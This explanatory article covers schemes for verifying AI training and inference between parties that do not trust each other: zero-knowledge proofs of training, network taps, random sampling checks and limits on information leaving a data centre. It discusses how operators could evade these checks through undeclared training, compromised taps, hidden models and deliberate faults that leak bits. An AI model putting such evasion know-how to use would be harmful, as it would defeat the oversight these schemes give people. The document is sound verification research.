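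Users depend entirely on the chip to keep their conversations private and prevent unauthorized actions, even if every reply comes with a valid zero-knowledge proof. An attacker with a stolen signing key could run the committed model on an unprotected machine and still supply those proofs. Users would get the right answers while the attacker copied their conversations or used the assistant's access to their mailboxes.

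## Verifying training runs between parties that do not trust each other

Attestation works only if both sides trust the chip that signs the report. Two rival states that agree to limit AI development may have no such chip, because each would suspect the other of stealing the signing keys or pressuring a manufacturer. Each would also want to keep its own models secret. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that such parties might want to check, including the properties of a training run, whether agreed safety tests were used and how much computing capacity each side has.

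A proof about a declared training run can show that a state carried out that run, but not that the same machines did nothing else, which the state's rival also wants to know.

### What a proof of training leaves out

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. Suppose that the two-weight model from the beginning, with weights (3, 5), answers 11 to the input (2, 1), but the training data give 13 as the right answer. The output is 2 too low. A simple training rule multiplies this error by each input and by a small rate, here 0.1, and adds the result to the weight:

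*w₁* = 3 + 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 3.4
*w₂* = 5 + 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 5.2

The new weights give 12, which is closer. A proof of training covers a long chain of such steps. *ZKBoost* (2026) gives a typical definition, in which the proof shows that the prover knows a dataset D and a model M that match published commitments and satisfy M = Train(D).

Like a proof about a reply, this proof would still be valid if the state had used most of its machines to train a much larger model at the same time. The state also has to show what *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes as the absence of undeclared work on the cluster. This claim covers everything the machines did, including anything that left no record, so the operator has no witness for it that a circuit could check.

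Proofs of training are also slower than proofs of inference, because each training step runs the model forwards, then backwards to work out how each weight contributed to the error, and then updates the weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove one step for a small image-recognition network. Their own system proves only the finished model's score on test texts, which the auditor chooses after the company has committed to the model. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations take 131 seconds to prove. This is useful for an audit, but it can't verify a limit on training computation, because the score doesn't show how much computation went into the model.

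### Tying a training run to the network

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes to prove samples of the training process itself. It targets the pre-training (the first and usually longest phase) of a model like Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights.

Before the run, the trainer publishes a commitment to a training specification, the dataset and the initial weights. The specification describes one complete step, including the model's layers, the order of the data, the messages between machines and the order in which the GPUs add numbers. During the run, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the trainer publishes these hashes in a chain. The trainer learns which parts the auditor will check only after the auditor has signed the end of the chain.

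All of these commitments come from the trainer, who could in principle publish a consistent record of a run that never took place. The design therefore adds a network tap, a device that copies and hashes the traffic between machines. A large model doesn't fit on one machine, so the machines training it have to exchange results at every step.

Suppose that the toy model is the first half of a larger network. Machine 1 computes 11 and sends it to machine 2, and a tap on the cable hashes the message. If the auditor later asks about this step, the trainer has to prove two things:

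- The committed weights (3, 5) and the committed input (2, 1) give 11.
- The number 11 appears in the right place in the message that the tap hashed.

The second part links the proof to the live run, because the hash comes from a device that was monitoring the cable during the run.

The numbers have to match the tap's record to the last bit, so a proof about a rounded copy of the model, like FlashProve's, would not work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the zkVM to check the GPU's actual arithmetic. Its circuit would split each decimal number into a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, all of which are whole numbers. It would then check that the GPU multiplied, added and rounded them by the standard rules. They estimate that this would take about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition.

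The trainer reruns the step on GPUs and passes the intermediate numbers to the zkVM, which checks them against the commitments without repeating the whole step. Most of the computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. With exact arithmetic, one can quickly check that A × B = C by multiplying both sides by a random column of numbers *r* and comparing A(B*r*) with C*r*. Rounding makes this test unreliable, because the two sides round in different places and can differ even when C is right. The auditor instead picks 4,605 random entries of C, and the zkVM recomputes only those. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the probability of missing all of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

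### Three kinds of proof and their cost

The trainer makes the first proof, called the genesis proof, before the run begins. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the trainer runs one full training step on them from the committed initial weights. This shows that the specification describes a computation the trainer's system can perform.

In-training step proofs follow throughout the run. The auditor can ask about anything from a single operation to a whole step:

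| Check | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost | Number in an example plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 s | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 1.8 min | $60 | 500 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 min | $360 | 100 |
| A whole step | 7 h | $14,000 | 10 |

The third kind, the ex-ante attestation, enforces limits that the trainer accepted in advance. For example, European law applies extra rules to models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations, but relies on companies to report the figure themselves. Under this scheme, the trainer would commit to a maximum, and each step proof would carry a running total:

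total after step *t* = total before + operations in step *t* ≤ maximum

This takes one addition and one comparison per step. But the total includes only declared steps, so the auditor still needs the tap to find out whether any steps went undeclared. The tap counts the exchanges between machines, and the auditor can see without any proof whether there were more than the declared steps require.

The example plan costs about $326,000, or a third of a percent of a $100 million training run. Most of the added expense is in the training itself. Making the GPUs' arithmetic repeatable slows training by 1.6% to 8.2%, and hashing adds an estimated 0.5% to 1.5%, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the total at 2% to 10%. They measured the slowdown on a model with seven billion weights, running on eight GPUs. The proving costs were calculated for a system that nobody has built, and the researchers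 concede that the assumed proving speed may be optimistic.

The low-cost plan also provides less certainty than the paper's main security figure suggests. That figure assumes the auditor checks 1,000 steps. If 1% of all steps break the specification, the chance of missing all of them is then only about 0.004%. But 1,000 whole-step proofs would cost $14 million. The example plan includes only ten, which would have about a 10% chance of finding a bad step, and its cheaper checks each cover just one operation or a few layers. If only one step in a run of 100,000 were bad, even 1,000 checks would have a 99% chance of missing it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this and call their scheme "detection-grade".

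They reply that a limit on total computation is much easier to check than full compliance with a specification, because exceeding the limit by a wide margin affects much of the run. For instance, if half of the training examples came from outside the committed dataset, seven random checks would detect this with probability 1 − (1/2)⁷, or about 99%. They estimate that checking such a limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

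The auditor has to trust the zkVM, the public checking program and, above all, the tap. In the stronger version of the design, the auditor owns the tap. In the weaker version, a programmable network card in the trainer's servers does the hashing and signs its reports, so the auditor again has to trust a chip and its maker. The tap uses a secret key in its hashes so the auditor can't test guesses about the traffic. The paper assumes this key is safe and does not settle what happens if the tap is compromised.

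### Explaining everything that leaves the building

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes two hostile states with the best hackers in the world. Arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore proposes a system in which each side trusts only its own chips. It would work like this for a request to a language model:

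1. The request enters a group of a few hundred AI chips through a monitored cable, and the reply leaves the same way.
2. A tap hashes everything on the cable without interpreting it. Both sides receive and store the hashes.
3. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and writes a list of what each part contains.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator enters the matching data into an isolated computing environment inside the data centre.
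5. At least three computers work there in parallel: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each checks the data against the hashes and repeats the declared computation.
6. If the computers agree, a very short verdict leaves the environment.

If the operator can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different result, the declaration may be false or there may have been a technical fault, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate if the three computers disagree, and in that case no verdict is released.

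Repeating a large model's work requires fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Each side can therefore use a small, simple computer to supervise a fast one. The fast computer receives the inputs but not the output the operator declared, so it can't copy the expected answer. The simple computer then compares the fast computer's output with the declared one.

The tap's hashes tie the check to the live system, as in the first proposal. The verifier trusts the tap because the verifier supplied it. The operator receives a copy of everything the tap sends and can confirm that it consists only of correct hashes. Both sides have to trust the parts that copy and direct the light in the optical cables. These parts contain no electronics, and the simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Guards, cameras and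 inspections have to ensure that nobody changes the wiring.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how much information from undeclared computations could leave a group of machines. The better the declared computations predict each output, the less other information that output can carry. If they explain all the outgoing traffic, the results of other computations can't leave through it. A secretly trained model would be of little use if neither its weights nor its answers could leave. The building must also keep information from leaving by other routes. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold such leaks below a few thousand bits per second, but not to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years to leak.

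A tap still can't detect a computation that sends nothing. As an optional check, Cankaya suggests filling a machine's memory with random data and then requiring it to return randomly chosen pieces within a short time limit. A machine that returns the correct pieces in time has no space left for a hidden model at that moment. The check interrupts normal work for tens of minutes, or for hours if the machine has built-in disks.

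### Zero-knowledge proofs as the second choice

The isolated environment is the most sensitive part of the system, because the verifier's computer handles the operator's secrets there. A zero-knowledge proof would make it unnecessary. If *h* is the tap's hash, *m* the message, *x* the input and P the declared program, the operator would prove:

H(*m*) = *h*  and  P(*x*) = *m*

The value *h* comes from the verifier's own device, so the operator can't choose it to suit the proof. Cankaya still makes proofs "plan B", to be used when they are practical. This is mainly because proofs take a lot of computation and a GPU's rounding is hard to reproduce.

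The computing required may be the smaller of these obstacles, since the operator has to prove only a sample of replies. Cankaya imagines 200,000 GPUs that answer 17 billion requests a day. At zkLLM's speed, 100 more GPUs could prove about 11,000 replies a day. If all the proofs succeed, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the replies break the rules. FlashProve has since greatly reduced the computing such proofs need. At its measured speed, one H100 could produce proofs for about 9,300 requests a day, although the texts are shorter and FlashProve by default checks only one token in each.

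Rounding is a harder problem. An honest operator's recorded reply would often fail to match a proof about a whole-number model like FlashProve's. Unless the operator serves the whole-number model, as *Sable* requires, the proof has to reproduce the GPU's rounding. Cankaya has done this in ordinary software for a model with four billion weights, but not inside a proof.

### What 300 random checks show

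Both proposals depend on sampling, and the arithmetic is the same as for random challenges to a company's answers. If a share *p* of the recorded traffic does not match the declared work, the probability that *n* random checks find at least one mismatch is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total amount of traffic doesn't matter, so a verifier needs no more checks for a huge data centre than for a small one. Rarer mismatches take more work:

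| Random checks | Chance of finding a mismatch if 1% of records have one | If 0.1% have one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

These figures hold only under several assumptions:

- **The record is complete.** The 1% is a share of what the tap recorded, and the calculation says nothing about traffic or machines that the tap didn't cover.
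- **The choice is random and comes late.** The operator must not know which records the verifier will pick until the hashes are fixed. It also has to answer every request, and a missing record has to count as a failure.
- **Each check works.** If a check overlooked half of all mismatches, 300 checks would succeed only 78% of the time.
- **The records are comparable.** One percent of the records may stand for far more or less than 1% of the computation. If only one record in a million is false, 300 checks will almost certainly miss it, however important it is.

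A 95% chance of detection may be enough to deter a state that wants to keep a violation secret, because the state has to escape every audit. A violation that continues through three independent audits of this kind has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of escaping all of them.

A mismatch can occur even when nobody has cheated, because chips occasionally make silent errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 of them when training a model with 405 billion weights. If such errors caused one honest record in 10,000 to fail to match, a daily audit of 300 records would raise a false alarm about 11 times a year. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but a verifier who dismissed them all would let a cheater blame the hardware. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on an investigation process that requires more disclosure at each stage, and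 to test the system first to learn what its ordinary faults look like.

### Cost, rounding and unfinished parts

Critics of zero-knowledge proofs for training usually object to the amount of computation they require. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite one estimate of about 500,000 times the computation of the training itself. They reply that this figure applies to proving everything, and that sampling avoids most of it. Their calculation is sound, but the protocol also requires proving the backward pass in a GPU's own arithmetic, which nobody has yet done for a full language model. Their first goal is to do it for a model with only a million weights. They call proving the backward pass their riskiest step and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

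The paper lists 13 open problems and estimates that a working prototype is about 36 months away, compared with six to ten years for new verification chips. The "is possible" in its title therefore refers to an unbuilt design with a plausible development schedule. The paper starts with the simplest case and leaves mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning after pre-training, and runs spread over several data centres for later, but many leading models already depend on at least one of these.

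The two proposals deal differently with arithmetic that varies from run to run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues force the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order. The slowdown they measured grew from 1.6% with training texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% with texts of 8,192. When several GPUs in one server share the work of a single layer, the repeatable settings they tested cut the speed of the links between the GPUs by 64% to 89%. They hope to fix this with custom software. Cankaya argues that operators mostly need to keep better records. If they record the type of chip, the software versions, how they divided the work and how many requests the chip processed together, different hardware can reproduce the rounding later.

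The taps are easier to build at the edge of a data centre than inside it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. The first proposal needs taps on the internal links, which carry far more data, and no open, formally verified device can yet hash traffic at the required 400 billion bits per second. Someone must also work out which bytes on the cable correspond to which numbers in the model, and this can change with the settings of Nvidia's communication software.

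### A secret specification

Most earlier systems for proving AI computations hide a model's weights but reveal its design, which a company may value as highly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues publish only a hash of the specification. The auditor can work out the number of layers and the model's approximate size, but little else.

This creates the same difficulty as a hidden formula in ZKUNSAT, because a proof that a trainer followed a secret plan shows little if the plan could contain anything. The paper's solution is to make limits on the plan public. The trainer declares, for example, a maximum amount of computation or the absence of a reinforcement learning phase, and proves that the hidden plan respects that limit. This works well for quantities that a program can count. For the content of the training data, the paper suggests a public classifier that flags forbidden material, but the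 proof would then inherit the classifier's mistakes.

Cankaya doubts that a limit on total computation would satisfy rival states. They may want to know which models are in use and for what purposes, so the system records every message, and the rules for judging them can be set later. AI inspectors in the isolated environment could read the messages and report only a verdict. This is more flexible, but protecting the operator's secrets then depends on guards, wiring and three computers. Even if only verdicts are reported, the verifier's computer could leak one bit of information by causing a fault on purpose, so Cankaya proposes a limit on the number of faults, after which the two sides investigate. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* looks for a compromise, a property that ordinary inference has but large-scale training necessarily lacks, and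 that a verifier could check without learning what the machines computed.

### Hardware that nobody observes

In the first proposal, the taps capture traffic between servers but not between the GPUs inside one server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that protected hardware in the GPUs might one day cover those links, but current chips can't do this at the necessary speed. Other physical measurements might help fill such gaps. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), for example, uses the current a GPU draws to check what its operator says it is doing.

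Neither proposal can find a data centre that a state has not declared, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* explicitly leaves this problem out. A tap can help show that a known cluster did only its declared work, but inspectors first need to know where all the clusters are.
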